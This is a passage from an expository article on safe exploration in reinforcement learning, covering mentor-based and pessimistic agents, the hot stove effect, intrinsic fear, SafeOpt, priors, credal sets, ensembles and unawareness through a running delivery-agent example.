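For the theorem, Cohen and colleagues also assume that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to near-maximal rewards forever, which they call the No Heaven assumption. An agent that had already found such rewards could stop experimenting because it would have nothing more to gain. The maximum reward can still occur infinitely often under this assumption, as long as it doesn't fill most of the period the agent cares about. The three existing asymptotically optimal agents they review would try everything even in an environment that violated the assumption.

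An agent with the guarantee therefore cannot refuse a dangerous action forever. But the theorem does not establish when the agent will be destroyed, which might be long after its useful life. A designer can also drop the guarantee, since few people need a delivery agent to succeed in an environment where the 51st crash brings an enormous reward.

An agent that maximises expected reward under a Bayesian prior may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives nothing before some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that B will never give a reward. It values reward at each step 10% less than at the one before. Trying B immediately is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for always choosing A, so the agent experiments. If it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that B will never give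 a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, which is less than A's 0.5, so the agent never tries B again, even if B would give rewards from step 200.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor (a person or trusted policy that can choose actions for it) and defers more often when it expects to learn more. Its reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while its rate of deferring falls to zero. It could still reach a catastrophe by generalising badly when it acts for itself.

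### The hot stove effect

The Bayesian agent stopped trying B after a bad result, as people and organisations often do. Jerker Denrell and James March named this pattern the hot stove effect in 2001. A learner goes back to options that turned out well and avoids those that turned out badly. Later trials therefore correct its estimate of an option that did unusually well at first, but its estimate of one that did unusually badly stays too low because it stops trying that option.

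*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that the bias arises even when a learner only takes a smaller sample after a bad start, without avoiding the option completely. In the paper's illustration, a learner twice tries an option with an average payoff of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the average of the two payoffs is positive, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more.

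Suppose the first two payoffs average +1. Ten more payoffs, each zero on average, lower the expected final average to 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, a single further payoff raises the expected average only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but later payoffs offset less of a bad start. Over all possible starts, the expected final average is −0.141, and 59% of learners end with a negative average. When payoffs vary five times as much, the bias is five times as large.

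The learner in this example wrongly treats a plain average as an unbiased estimate, even though the sample size depended on the early results. A Bayesian learner with a correct prior doesn't make this mistake, and Denrell proves that the average belief across many such learners is unbiased. But when payoffs and the prior both follow normal distributions, most of these learners end up below the prior average. Those who start with a low estimate collect little data and tend to stay low, while those who start high collect a lot, which brings some of them down. The estimates that remain high are far enough above the prior average to offset the larger number below it. A rational learner will therefore probably underestimate a typical option.

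For rare catastrophes, early results usually make an agent too optimistic rather than too pessimistic, as the delivery agent's 500 clean trips did. In the hot stove effect, further trials correct excessive optimism, but on the shortcut the agent has to crash to get that correction.

### Losing a hazard the agent had learned

An agent that survives a catastrophe may not keep avoiding it, because it can forget the experience. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues described this problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018). They studied deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to predict the return from each action. These agents usually train on a replay buffer, a store of recent experience.

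Early in training, the agent runs into catastrophes, and the network learns to predict low returns near them, so the agent starts avoiding them. New experience then pushes the old catastrophes out of the replay buffer, and the network trains only on safe situations. With no data to correct them, its predictions about dangerous situations drift as the network changes, until the agent goes back and has another catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember that it shouldn't.

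Keeping everything in the buffer only slows the forgetting. If one trip in 50,000 ended in a crash and the network trains on random batches of 32 trips, only about one batch in 1,600 will contain the crash. An agent that stores a separate value for each state in a table doesn't have this problem, because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. But tables become impractical when there are too many states to list.

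Lipton and colleagues added a second network, a "fear model", that predicts whether a catastrophe is likely within a few steps. Half of each training batch for this model comes from a store of safe states and half from a store of states that came shortly before a catastrophe. The second store keeps every state, which is feasible because catastrophes are infrequent. The agent multiplies the fear model's prediction by a constant λ and subtracts the result from the value it is learning. If the best policy is in the danger zone for at most a fraction ε of the time, the penalty lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε.

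On simple test problems, agents with the fear model learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely, while ordinary deep Q-networks kept repeating it. Lipton and colleagues also tested the model on Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. It raised the score in *Seaquest* and *Asteroids*, reduced catastrophes in *Asteroids*, and helped most in *Freeway*.

These agents could lose thousands of lives while they learned. The danger store is empty until the first catastrophe, so at best the method prevents a second one. Someone must also have defined which states count as catastrophes.

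### Hazards that give warning

All of this assumes the agent learns about a hazard only by encountering it. Many hazards are preceded by warning signs. Ice gets thinner before it breaks, and a car begins to slide before it leaves the road. An agent that notices such signs can learn where the danger is and turn back.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes how a novice learns to fly a model helicopter. The novice lifts it barely off the ground and sets it down again, and for a long time stays low enough that switching it off would still land it safely. The paper similarly defines exploration as safe if an agent recalled at a random moment could return home with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level.

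The agent needs a single return plan that works with the required probability, given its uncertainty. Knowing that some way back exists is not enough. If the way home from a valley is either the upper or the lower path, and the wrong one is fatal, the agent shouldn't enter the valley until it knows which path is safe.

Finding the safe policies exactly can take an impractical amount of computing, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter test that is easier to compute. They simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. It started with a rough height map made from orbit and could measure nearby heights without driving to them. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

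| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy of the height map) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety requirement | 3,214 |

Even the most cautious rover in the table learned more than twice as much as the one with no safety requirement, which soon got stuck in a crater. Caution can help an agent learn, because surviving gives it more time. But among the cautious rovers, those that accepted more risk learned more, and a safety level of 1 allowed no exploration.

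The rover could learn to avoid craters without entering one because it could see slopes from a distance and its designers had told it which slopes it could climb. It only had to learn where the craters were, not that they were traps.

### Extending a safe region step by step

An agent that can't predict what an action will do can still assume that similar actions have similar results. The usual way to make this assumption precise is Lipschitz continuity. If $f(x)$ measures how safe action $x$ is, Lipschitz continuity means that $f$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two actions.

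Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built an algorithm called SafeOpt on this idea. It starts with a "seed set" containing at least one action that the designer knows to be safe, and it has a safety threshold $h$. After measuring a safe action $x'$, it may treat a new action $x$ as safe if

$$f(x') - L\,d(x',x) \ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. Because measurements are noisy, SafeOpt replaces $f(x')$ with a lower confidence bound. It then measures whichever action it is most uncertain about, among those that might enlarge the safe set or turn out to be the best.

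Suppose the delivery agent uses this rule to find out how fast it can drive. It measures the stopping margin, the distance in metres that would remain between it and the car ahead after emergency braking, which must not fall below zero. The designer knows that 30 km/h is safe and that the margin shrinks by at most 2 metres for each extra km/h. At 30 km/h the agent measures a margin of 20 metres, so speeds up to 40 km/h must be safe. At 40 it measures 14 metres, which extends the safe range to 47, and at 47 it measures 9.8 metres, which extends it to 51.9. If the true rate is 0.6 metres per km/h, the steps keep getting smaller, and the agent's speed approaches the true limit of 63.3 km/h without passing it.

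Some safe actions remain out of reach. If a second range of safe speeds lay beyond a dangerous one, the agent could not reach it and might miss the best option. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only a near-optimal choice among the actions that the agent can reach safely.

The idea extends to agents whose actions move them from place to place. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) adds the requirement that the agent can reach a new state safely and return from it. A successor, *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026), presents a method that needs far less computation than earlier ones because the computation per update no longer grows with the amount of data. In tests that included real Martian terrain data, the method found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier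 method and never entered an unsafe one. It assumes that the agent knows a safe starting region, the value of $L$, and exactly where each move will take it. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) lets the agent learn the effects of its actions as it goes, but still starts it in a known safe region.

### Where the smoothness assumption comes from

SafeOpt's guarantees rely on confidence bounds that are valid only if the designer supplies a correct limit on the norm of $f$, a measure of how complicated the function is. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently cannot derive this limit from what they know about a machine. In their simulations, a wrong limit led to significant safety violations. They also report that earlier implementations replaced the theoretical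 bounds with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, and so lost the guarantee.

The safety of their alternative depends only on a known $L$ and a limit on measurement noise. Engineers can sometimes get $L$ from physics or a detailed simulation. But according to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm, and the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also describes finding a valid limit as "not trivial".

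The agent can't safely measure $L$ for itself either. $f$ may be steepest in the region the agent hasn't entered, and the method is supposed to stop it from going there to check. Data from the safe region can show that $L$ is too small, but not that it is large enough, so the designer has to set $L$ by judging how $f$ behaves where the agent has never been.

### Cliffs and random failures

A cliff is a place where $f$ drops too fast for the chosen $L$. Suppose the tyres lose their grip on a bend in the shortcut at 50 km/h. The stopping margin is still 8.6 metres at 49 km/h, but at 50 the car skids, which counts as a margin of −50. The agent has measured a margin of 9.8 metres at 47 km/h and concluded that it can go up to 51.9. Its measurements did not reveal the skid, so it crashes even though it follows the rule exactly.

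To allow for the skid, a designer would have to set $L$ to about 59 instead of 2. The agent's first step from 30 km/h would then be a third of a km/h, and it would need about 80 steps to reach 49. If the drop were instantaneous, no finite $L$ would be large enough. A larger $L$ protects against steeper drops but slows learning, and as $L$ grows the agent behaves more like the one that avoided every new road.

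Smoothness describes how results change as the agent moves away from what it knows, so it doesn't help the agent avoid random failures in familiar places. The delivery agent has taken the shortcut 500 times, and the 501st trip takes it no further from what it knows. If each trip has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, results don't gradually worsen before a crash, so the agent has no warning that would let it turn back.

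Step-by-step methods treat variation between repeated trials as noise around an average, and the designer has to specify how large the noise can be. If the designer bases the figure on the 500 clean trips, the noise appears to be zero and the road appears safe. If the designer instead allows for any return between −10,000 and 10, the agent would need about 7.4 million trips to estimate the shortcut's average return to within 5 points with 95% confidence, based on a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality. At the true rate, about 7,400 of those trips would end in a crash.

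## Priors and sets of plausible models

An agent that cannot safely test the shortcut needs some other reason to give weight to a crash. A Bayesian agent gets one from its prior, which here is the distribution over possible crash rates that it holds before its first trip. After each trip, it shifts probability towards the rates that best predicted the result. If the prior gives some probability to rates above zero, trips without a crash can lower the estimated chance of a crash, but never to zero.

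### Imaginary crashes

Suppose the agent starts by treating every crash rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean trips, it puts the probability of a crash on the next trip at $1/(n+2)$, by a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. The agent would get the same figure by adding one imaginary crash and one imaginary clean trip to its record and taking the frequency. With 500 clean trips the probability is 1/502, about twice the true rate, and the shortcut's average return is

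$$10 - \frac{10{,}010}{502} \approx -9.9.$$

With the same prior, the detour has an average return of 4.8 after 50,000 trips without a crash, even if a crash there would also carry a penalty of 10,000. The agent therefore takes the detour even if it has no risk aversion.

The result depends on the imaginary crash. The uniform prior is a Beta distribution, and using Beta(a, b) amounts to adding *a* imaginary crashes and *b* imaginary clean trips. Beta(0.01, 1) adds only a hundredth of a crash, so an agent with that prior and the same 500 trips values the shortcut at 9.8 and takes it.

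| Prior | Crash probability after 500 clean trips | Shortcut's average return | Shortcut's CVaR at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 1 in 502 | −9.9 | −1,984 |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1 in 50,101 | 9.8 | −10 |
| Beta(0.001, 1) | 1 in 501,001 | 9.98 | 8 |
| No probability on crashes | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Risk aversion can now change the agent's choice, because CVaR at the 1% level can multiply a positive crash probability by 100. An agent with the Beta(0.01, 1) prior takes the shortcut if it maximises the average and the detour if it maximises CVaR. With Beta(0.001, 1) it takes the shortcut in both cases.

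Beta(0.01, 1) puts 87% of its probability on crash rates below one in a million. It may not look reckless, because its average crash rate before any trips is 1%, ten times the true rate, but 500 clean trips eliminate most of the high rates that make up the other 13%. A risk-neutral agent changes roads when the prior includes about a quarter of an imaginary crash, and the designer cannot learn from the 500 trips whether to set the prior above or below that amount.

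Records from similar roads might help the designer choose a prior. If those roads averaged one crash in 5,000 trips, the designer could use Beta(1, 4,999), which gives the shortcut an average return of 8.2 and a CVaR of −172 at the 1% level. The risk-averse agent would take the detour, but the risk-neutral one would take the shortcut, which is the wrong choice because the shortcut is five times as dangerous as those roads.

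Unlike the rule of three, a prior can also divide the remaining doubt between different disasters. Suppose the designer adds one imaginary crash and a billionth of an imaginary meteorite strike. Each clean trip lowers both probabilities by the same factor, so a crash remains a billion times as likely as a strike. The agent can then take precautions against crashes without refusing every trip because of meteorites.

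### Cromwell's rule

If an agent gives an event a prior probability of zero, no later evidence can raise it. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against using probabilities of 0 or 1 for anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they were mistaken. Lindley would leave perhaps one chance in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, since otherwise even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change his mind. An agent whose prior excludes crashes has the same difficulty. If it crashes and survives, under Bayes' rule it must divide zero by zero, which gives no new belief.

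In Lindley's example, a prior probability of one in a million that the moon is made of cheese is enough because he could still examine the cheese and update on what he found. Before a catastrophe, the agent has only the prior's small probability to go on, so that probability has to be large enough to change its decision. A Beta(0.001, 1) prior obeys Cromwell's rule by not ruling out the catastrophe, but an agent using it takes the shortcut even at α = 1%.

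### When the tail decides everything

A remote outcome can also get so much weight that it dominates the decision. The standard example comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) studied what happens when people are unsure of both the outcome and the shape of its distribution.

A network that predicted a normal distribution for the shortcut, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, assigned a return of −10,000 or worse a probability with more than 21 million zeros after the decimal point. This calculation assumes the standard deviation is known. If the agent estimates it from the data, using a conventional prior, its prediction becomes a Student t distribution, and the probability has about 1,300 zeros after 500 trips or 15 after five trips.

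Weitzman calls this "tail fattening" and shows that it persists after Bayesian learning. A normal distribution's tail shrinks faster than exponentially, while a fattened tail can shrink only as a power of the loss. If the harm grows fast enough as outcomes get worse, harm times probability never becomes negligible, and the expected loss can be infinite. Weitzman argues that for climate change, the effect of a fattened tail can outweigh that of discounting, which gives future harms less weight than present ones.

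The economist William Nordhaus traced the infinite expected loss to fat tails combined with unlimited exposure. If losses are limited, the expected loss is finite and its size depends on the limit. The delivery agent's losses are limited, since a crash scores 10,010 points less than an ordinary trip. Even the fat tail from five trips would lower the shortcut's value by only a tiny fraction of a point. Uncertainty about the spread of ordinary trips therefore does not replace a prior that treats a crash as a separate outcome.

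### Sets whose size depends on the evidence

A designer who doesn't trust any single prior can give the agent a set of distributions, called a credal set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) attributes much of the theory of credal sets to Isaac Levi and Peter Walley. It describes one of the recent agents that judge each choice by its lowest expected value over a set. The designer still has to decide which distributions belong in the set.

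One rule uses likelihood, the probability that a candidate distribution gives to the data. The agent finds the candidate that fits best and keeps every other whose likelihood is at least a fraction $c$ of the best one's. After $k$ clean trips the best fit is a crash probability of zero, under which a clean record is certain. The agent therefore keeps every $p$ for which $(1-p)^k \ge c$, or

$$p \le 1 - c^{1/k}.$$

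With $c$ = 5%, crash probabilities up to 0.6% remain plausible for the shortcut and up to 0.006% for the detour. A pessimistic agent picks the action whose worst value over the set is best, so it compares −50 with 4.4 and takes the detour. The rule of three gave the same figures, but the likelihood rule also works for records that contain crashes and for models with many outcomes. The exact choice of $c$ matters little here, since any value below about 78% leads to the detour.

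With a fixed list of outcomes, the likelihood set is a Burg entropy ball, which can include distributions that give probability to unseen outcomes. Its radius is $\log(1/c)$ divided by the number of observations, so the agent trusts the well-travelled road more than the other, whereas a ball of fixed radius made it distrust both equally. But a likelihood set does not distinguish crashes from meteorite strikes, so the designer still has to decide which disasters the candidate distributions may include.

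### Three planners and a hidden hazard

Löhr and colleagues combined likelihood sets with CVaR in their simulated car, which had to choose between a safe detour and a direct road through three hazard cells on an 11 by 13 grid. The car lost 1 point for each step, gained 40 for reaching the goal, and lost 8 for a crash, which ended the drive.

The planners received only counts of visits and crashes for each cell, with far fewer visits to hazard cells than to safe ones. For each of 150 random seeds, every planner chose a route from the data, and the car drove each route 1,000 times.

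| Planner | Crash probabilities it used | Goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Recorded frequencies | Highest average reward | Crashed in about 27% of drives |
| CVaR on point estimates | Recorded frequencies | Best CVaR at the 10% level | Drove into the hazard while it had no recorded crashes, and avoided it with enough data |
| CVaR over a credal set | Every probability with at least 15% of the best likelihood | Best worst-case CVaR at the 10% level | Never crashed, with any amount of data |

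The direct road has the higher expected reward, so the average planner met its goal by taking it. The two CVaR planners were equally risk-averse and had the same data, so the difference between them comes from the credal set. After one clean visit to a hazard cell, the set included crash probabilities up to 85%. This upper limit fell to 21% after eight clean visits and to 9% after twenty. Even 9% per cell, over three cells in a row, was far too high for a planner focused on the worst tenth of drives.

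The detour's safety was also somewhat uncertain. After a thousand visits without a crash, each safe cell still had a possible crash probability of about 0.19%, which came to 4.6% over the whole detour. If the data had included fewer visits to those cells, the planner would have had no reason to prefer the detour. The planner's success therefore depended on having plenty of evidence about a safe alternative, which the delivery agent also has.

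On a larger map of 100 by 120 cells, the direct route crossed a belt of hazard cells twelve rows deep, each with a 1.2% chance of a crash, for a total risk of about 13.5%. The planner using CVaR on point estimates took this route even after 67 visits to every hazard cell, and reliably avoided it only after 167. The credal planner took the detour from the first visit and never crashed.

The belt had 329 cells, so at 67 visits each the data contained about 265 crashes on average, and crashes were no longer completely absent. But about 45% of the cells had no recorded crashes by chance, and a planner that relies on each cell's own crash frequency can build a route from those. Its search for the best route in effect selects the cells whose danger the data most understate.

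### Ensembles as a substitute for the set

Counting works when the agent returns to the same few cells. A neural network that drives from sensor readings rarely sees the same input twice, and nobody can check every possible setting of its weights for plausibility. Engineers usually train an ensemble instead, which is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. If the networks disagree about an action, the agent treats this as a sign of ignorance.

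Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, built an agent called 1R2R that applies a single risk measure to both chance and ignorance. It learns from a fixed dataset in four steps:

1. It trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and reward.
2. For an action it is considering, it draws a batch of possible next states from the members' pooled predictions.
3. It reweights the batch towards the states with the lowest value, as CVaR does, and picks the next state from the result.
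4. It trains its policy on these gloomy imaginary journeys together with the real data.

If the members' predictions follow normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and their means vary with standard deviation $\sigma_E$, then CVaR at the 10% level lowers the value of an action by about

$$1.75\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

where $K$ is how steeply value changes with the next state. With $K$ = 1, chance of 3 and disagreement of 4, the penalty is 8.8. If the members agreed completely, it would be 5.3, whether or not they were right.

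In a simulated currency-trading task, the average score in the worst 10% of episodes was 64.0 for 1R2R and 31.4 for a version without the reweighting. The reweighting lowered the overall average from 99.7 to 78.8. A version with one network instead of an ensemble still scored 61.3 in the worst episodes, so most of the benefit on this task came from guarding against randomness in the task. The ensemble had a clearer effect on robot tasks with no randomness, where removing it made training unstable on some datasets.

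Rigter and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks predict a single bell curve, which is unsuitable when outcomes fall into separate clusters. The shortcut's outcomes form two such clusters, one at 10 and the other at −10,000.

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) used a more flexible kind of prediction to train a real one-tenth-scale car to drive fast over rough ground. Each network in their ensemble divides the range of possible returns into bins and assigns a probability to each bin. The car maximises the CVaR of the pooled distribution, which can never exceed the average of the members' CVaRs.

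Suppose five networks predict the return from the shortcut. Four predict a return of 10 for certain, and the fifth gives a crash a 5% chance. The pooled chance of a crash is 1%, so at α = 1% the pooled CVaR is −10,000, while the average of the five separate CVaRs is −1,992. With pooling, the fifth network's prediction is enough to rule out the shortcut. In a simulated rollover that Stachowicz and Levine examined, only one member of the ensemble predicted the failure. The pooled average stayed high, but the pooled CVaR fell sharply.

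During training, the real car had two failures, compared with four for a standard method. None of its failures happened above 2 metres per second, compared with two of the standard method's. It also ended up faster, at 3.32 metres per second against 2.92. These numbers are small, but simulations on flat ground gave a similar result, with an average of 69 rollovers in training against 287. Removing the parts that represent ignorance raised the average from 69 to 122. The car started with a speed limit and raised it only as the networks' uncertainty fell, so its designers had to know beforehand that driving slowly was safe. The simulated car also had many rollovers to learn from, so the result does not show that an ensemble can predict a kind of failure that is absent from all its members' training data.

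### Members that agree and are wrong

Ten networks trained on the delivery agent's 500 clean trips would all learn to predict 10 for the shortcut, because that prediction minimises each one's training error. Their disagreement would be close to zero, and the agent would take this as a sign that the prediction is reliable. In unfamiliar situations, the networks may disagree because they started from different random weights, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that they will. Networks with the same design and data can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

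RACER adds a term to the training objective that spreads out the predicted returns for actions beyond the car's current limits, rather than relying on disagreement to arise on its own. This works when the designer can specify which actions are unfamiliar.

Löhr and colleagues tested whether existing credal sets for neural networks, several of them built from ensembles, widen when the data change. They trained image classifiers on pictures of blood cells and then corrupted the test pictures at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell considerably, but the sets barely widened. They argue that the width depends more on the training procedure than on the case being classified, because disagreement among models trained on the same data determines it.

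The ensembles did even worse on some images of a different kind. When an ensemble trained only on blood cells was given one picture of a blood cell and one breast scan, it was more uncertain about the breast scan just 2.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Their own method compares a new case with the training cases, using features that a network has learned, and counts close matches as evidence. When there are few close matches, the likelihood rule leaves a wide set of plausible models. In the comparison of blood cells with breast scans, the method was more uncertain about the scan 98% of the time. It still depends on the learned features, so a dangerous case whose features resemble those of many safe ones would get a narrow set.

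A simulated hospital shows how the wider sets can help with decisions. Each patient was healthy, had flu or had sepsis, and the program could send them home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The penalty was 20 for sending a septic patient home and 2 for admitting one to intensive care. Some septic patients had unusual symptoms, but almost everyone with such symptoms in the training data was healthy.

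When the training data contained none of these unusual septic patients, a network trained to minimise its worst losses failed just as an ordinary network did. The similarity method kept the average cost of the worst 10% of cases (the tail cost) at about 6.9, close to the 6.4 it reached when the data included all 120 of these patients. When the data included six, the similarity method reduced the tail cost from the ordinary network's 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the mean cost from 1.63 to 1.97. Ensemble sets with the same decision rule also reduced the tail cost, but they sent nearly everyone to intensive care and roughly tripled the mean cost.

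The similarity method detected that it had little evidence about unusual patients, but its designers had already listed sepsis as a possible diagnosis and set the penalty for missing it at 20.

### The pessimistic agent

The credal planner had one adjustable number per cell. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applied pessimism to a far larger class of models to avoid failures that the designers cannot specify. It points out that earlier robust methods assumed roughly accurate probabilities for every part of the environment, which an agent could get only by observing the failures it was supposed to avoid.

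Their agent has a prior over a countable class of world-models. Each world-model is a program that predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history, so the agent need never see the same situation twice. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates the probability of every world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until their total probability exceeds β, for example 95%.
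3. It calculates, for each policy, the lowest expected return that any of the kept models predicts, and selects the policy for which this figure is highest.
4. It estimates what a mentor would achieve, by drawing at random one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs. If this estimate beats its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if its pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

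A higher β keeps more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

The main theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. It states that

$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model μ. $c_E$ is the relative prior probability of a second model, which matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

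The proof relies on this pessimistic twin. Until $E$ happens, the twin and the true model make identical predictions, so their probabilities stay in the ratio $c_E$ to 1. If β is high enough, the agent must include the twin to reach its quota. The twin assigns any action that causes $E$ a value of zero, the lowest possible. The agent therefore picks another action, or hands over to the mentor if every action is worth zero.

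For the delivery agent, one twin predicts that a crash ends all reward. This twin is in the class because the class contains every program up to some limit of complexity, including programs that check for a crash and give no reward after one. Nobody therefore has to supply a record of crashes, estimate their probability or write −10,000 on a list.

The guarantee requires a very high β. Suppose the true model starts with a probability of 1% and the twin is a thousandth as probable. To be 99% sure of avoiding $E$, the designer must set β to 99.99999%, and a β of 95% guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true model gains probability. If it reached 50%, a β of 99.9995% would be enough. But a designer who cannot name the event cannot calculate $c_E$, and so cannot tell whether β is high enough without assuming a limit on how complicated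 the event might be.

The theorem also assumes that the true world-model is in the class. If it was left out, $w(\mu)$ is zero and the bound is meaningless. A class broad enough to make this assumption safe is far too large to compute with, and Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is tractable only when the class is very simple.

The theorem covers harmless and beneficial events as well as catastrophes. A sufficiently pessimistic delivery agent would not take the city's new bypass until the mentor had driven it, because some twin predicts ruin there too. Even so, the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. In one example, a mentor picks heads or tails at random although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent comes to choose heads more than half the time.

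### Priors that forbid everything else

Without a mentor, the same kind of hypothesis can stop an agent from ever learning. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter demonstrated this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) for AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. The prior gives each environment some probability, as Cromwell's rule requires, but Leike and Hutter showed that it can still make the agent follow almost any policy the designer chooses.

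The dogmatic prior gives a very high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. While the agent follows the policy, this environment makes the same predictions as the agent's other beliefs taken together, so its probability never changes.

Suppose the policy is to take the detour every day, and the agent is 99% sure that any other choice leads to zero reward forever. After a million trips on the detour, it is still 99% sure. Leaving could be worth at most 1% of the maximum reward, so the agent stays as long as it expects more than that from the detour. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, adds that the agent will deviate from the policy only when it expects very little reward from following it, because it then has little to lose.

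The dogmatic environment and the pessimistic agent's worst-case model both match ordinary experience until someone does something new, and then predict disaster. Experience of the old behaviour therefore cannot show whether the fear is sensible or groundless. If the mentor takes the bypass and arrives safely, the pessimistic agent drops the model that predicted ruin there, but AIXI has no mentor to try new actions for it.

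*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, making the agent explore, for example by Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random from its beliefs, acts for a time as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. If it is 99% sure that leaving the detour is fatal, about one draw in a hundred will still lead it to leave. It will then soon learn that leaving is safe, or be destroyed if it isn't.

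## Hazards the model has no way to represent

An agent whose log has columns only for each trip's duration and toll has no belief about crashes. This differs from expecting ruin if it ever leaves the detour, which is a belief about leaving. In *Unawareness*, a survey of the economic literature, Schipper (2014) distinguishes three conditions. Under risk, people know what could happen and how likely it is. Under ambiguity, they know what could happen but struggle to assign probabilities. Under unawareness, they can't conceive of everything that could happen.

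CVaR, total variation balls and Beta priors can all give more weight to an outcome the agent has listed. The two-column log has no entry for a crash, so an agent that used all three would only become more cautious about late arrivals and high tolls. Cromwell's rule doesn't help either, because the agent can't reserve probability for a particular outcome it cannot represent.

### Why standard models of knowledge leave no room for unawareness

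Economists ran into this problem when they studied contracts, which often fail to cover events that nobody foresaw. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who has a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations forbid a driveway where he wants one. He doesn't know about the restriction, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know, since the question has never occurred to him.

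A standard model of knowledge starts with a set of states, Ω, each of which describes one way the world might be. An event $E$ is the set of states in which some statement is true, $K(E)$ is the set of states in which the person knows it, and $U(E)$ is the set in which the person is unaware of it. Dekel and colleagues ask for three properties:

- Someone unaware of an event does not know that it is true, and does not know that they don't know.
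- Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular event.
- Someone unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models add that people know anything that is true in every state. Suppose the man is unaware of the regulations. He is then unaware of his own unawareness, so he does not know that he doesn't know about it. But nobody in the model ever knows of such unawareness, so "he does not know that he is unaware of the regulations" is true in every state. He must therefore know that statement, which contradicts the previous step. In symbols, with ¬ for "not",

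$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega) = \varnothing.$$

In a model where people know whatever is true in every state, no one is ever unaware of anything. Dropping that assumption helps little, because if people still know whatever follows from what they know, anyone unaware of a single event knows nothing at all.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same states for the analyst's description of the world and the person's own, which should be less complete. Later models therefore use several sets of states. In Schipper's example, the owner of a firm worth $100 a share is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, while a buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. The analyst's set of states covers both events, the owner's covers only the lawsuit, and the buyer's covers only the innovation.

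Some later writers think the 1998 result proves less than its title suggests. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, point out that it assumes the three properties hold in every state, including states included only to describe what the person considers possible. They build a three-state model in which the properties hold in the real state and the person is still unaware of something. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the standard states but revises the assumption about what people must know.

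In their own impossibility result, Fritz and Lederman prove that anyone aware of one thing in a standard model is aware of everything, if being aware of a statement means being aware of its negation and being aware of "A and B" means being aware of each part. They avoid this conclusion by distinguishing three senses of "aware": paying attention to something, having the concepts to think about it, and being able to process it. They argue that standard models may be inadequate for one of these senses, but that there is no reason to think so for the other two.

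In all these models, someone outside the agent has to write down what the agent is missing, and for the delivery agent this matters more than the dispute. The firm's owner can't work out the value of an innovation that none of the owner's states mentions, and the two-column agent can't work out how much harm a crash would do.

### Moving probability after a discovery

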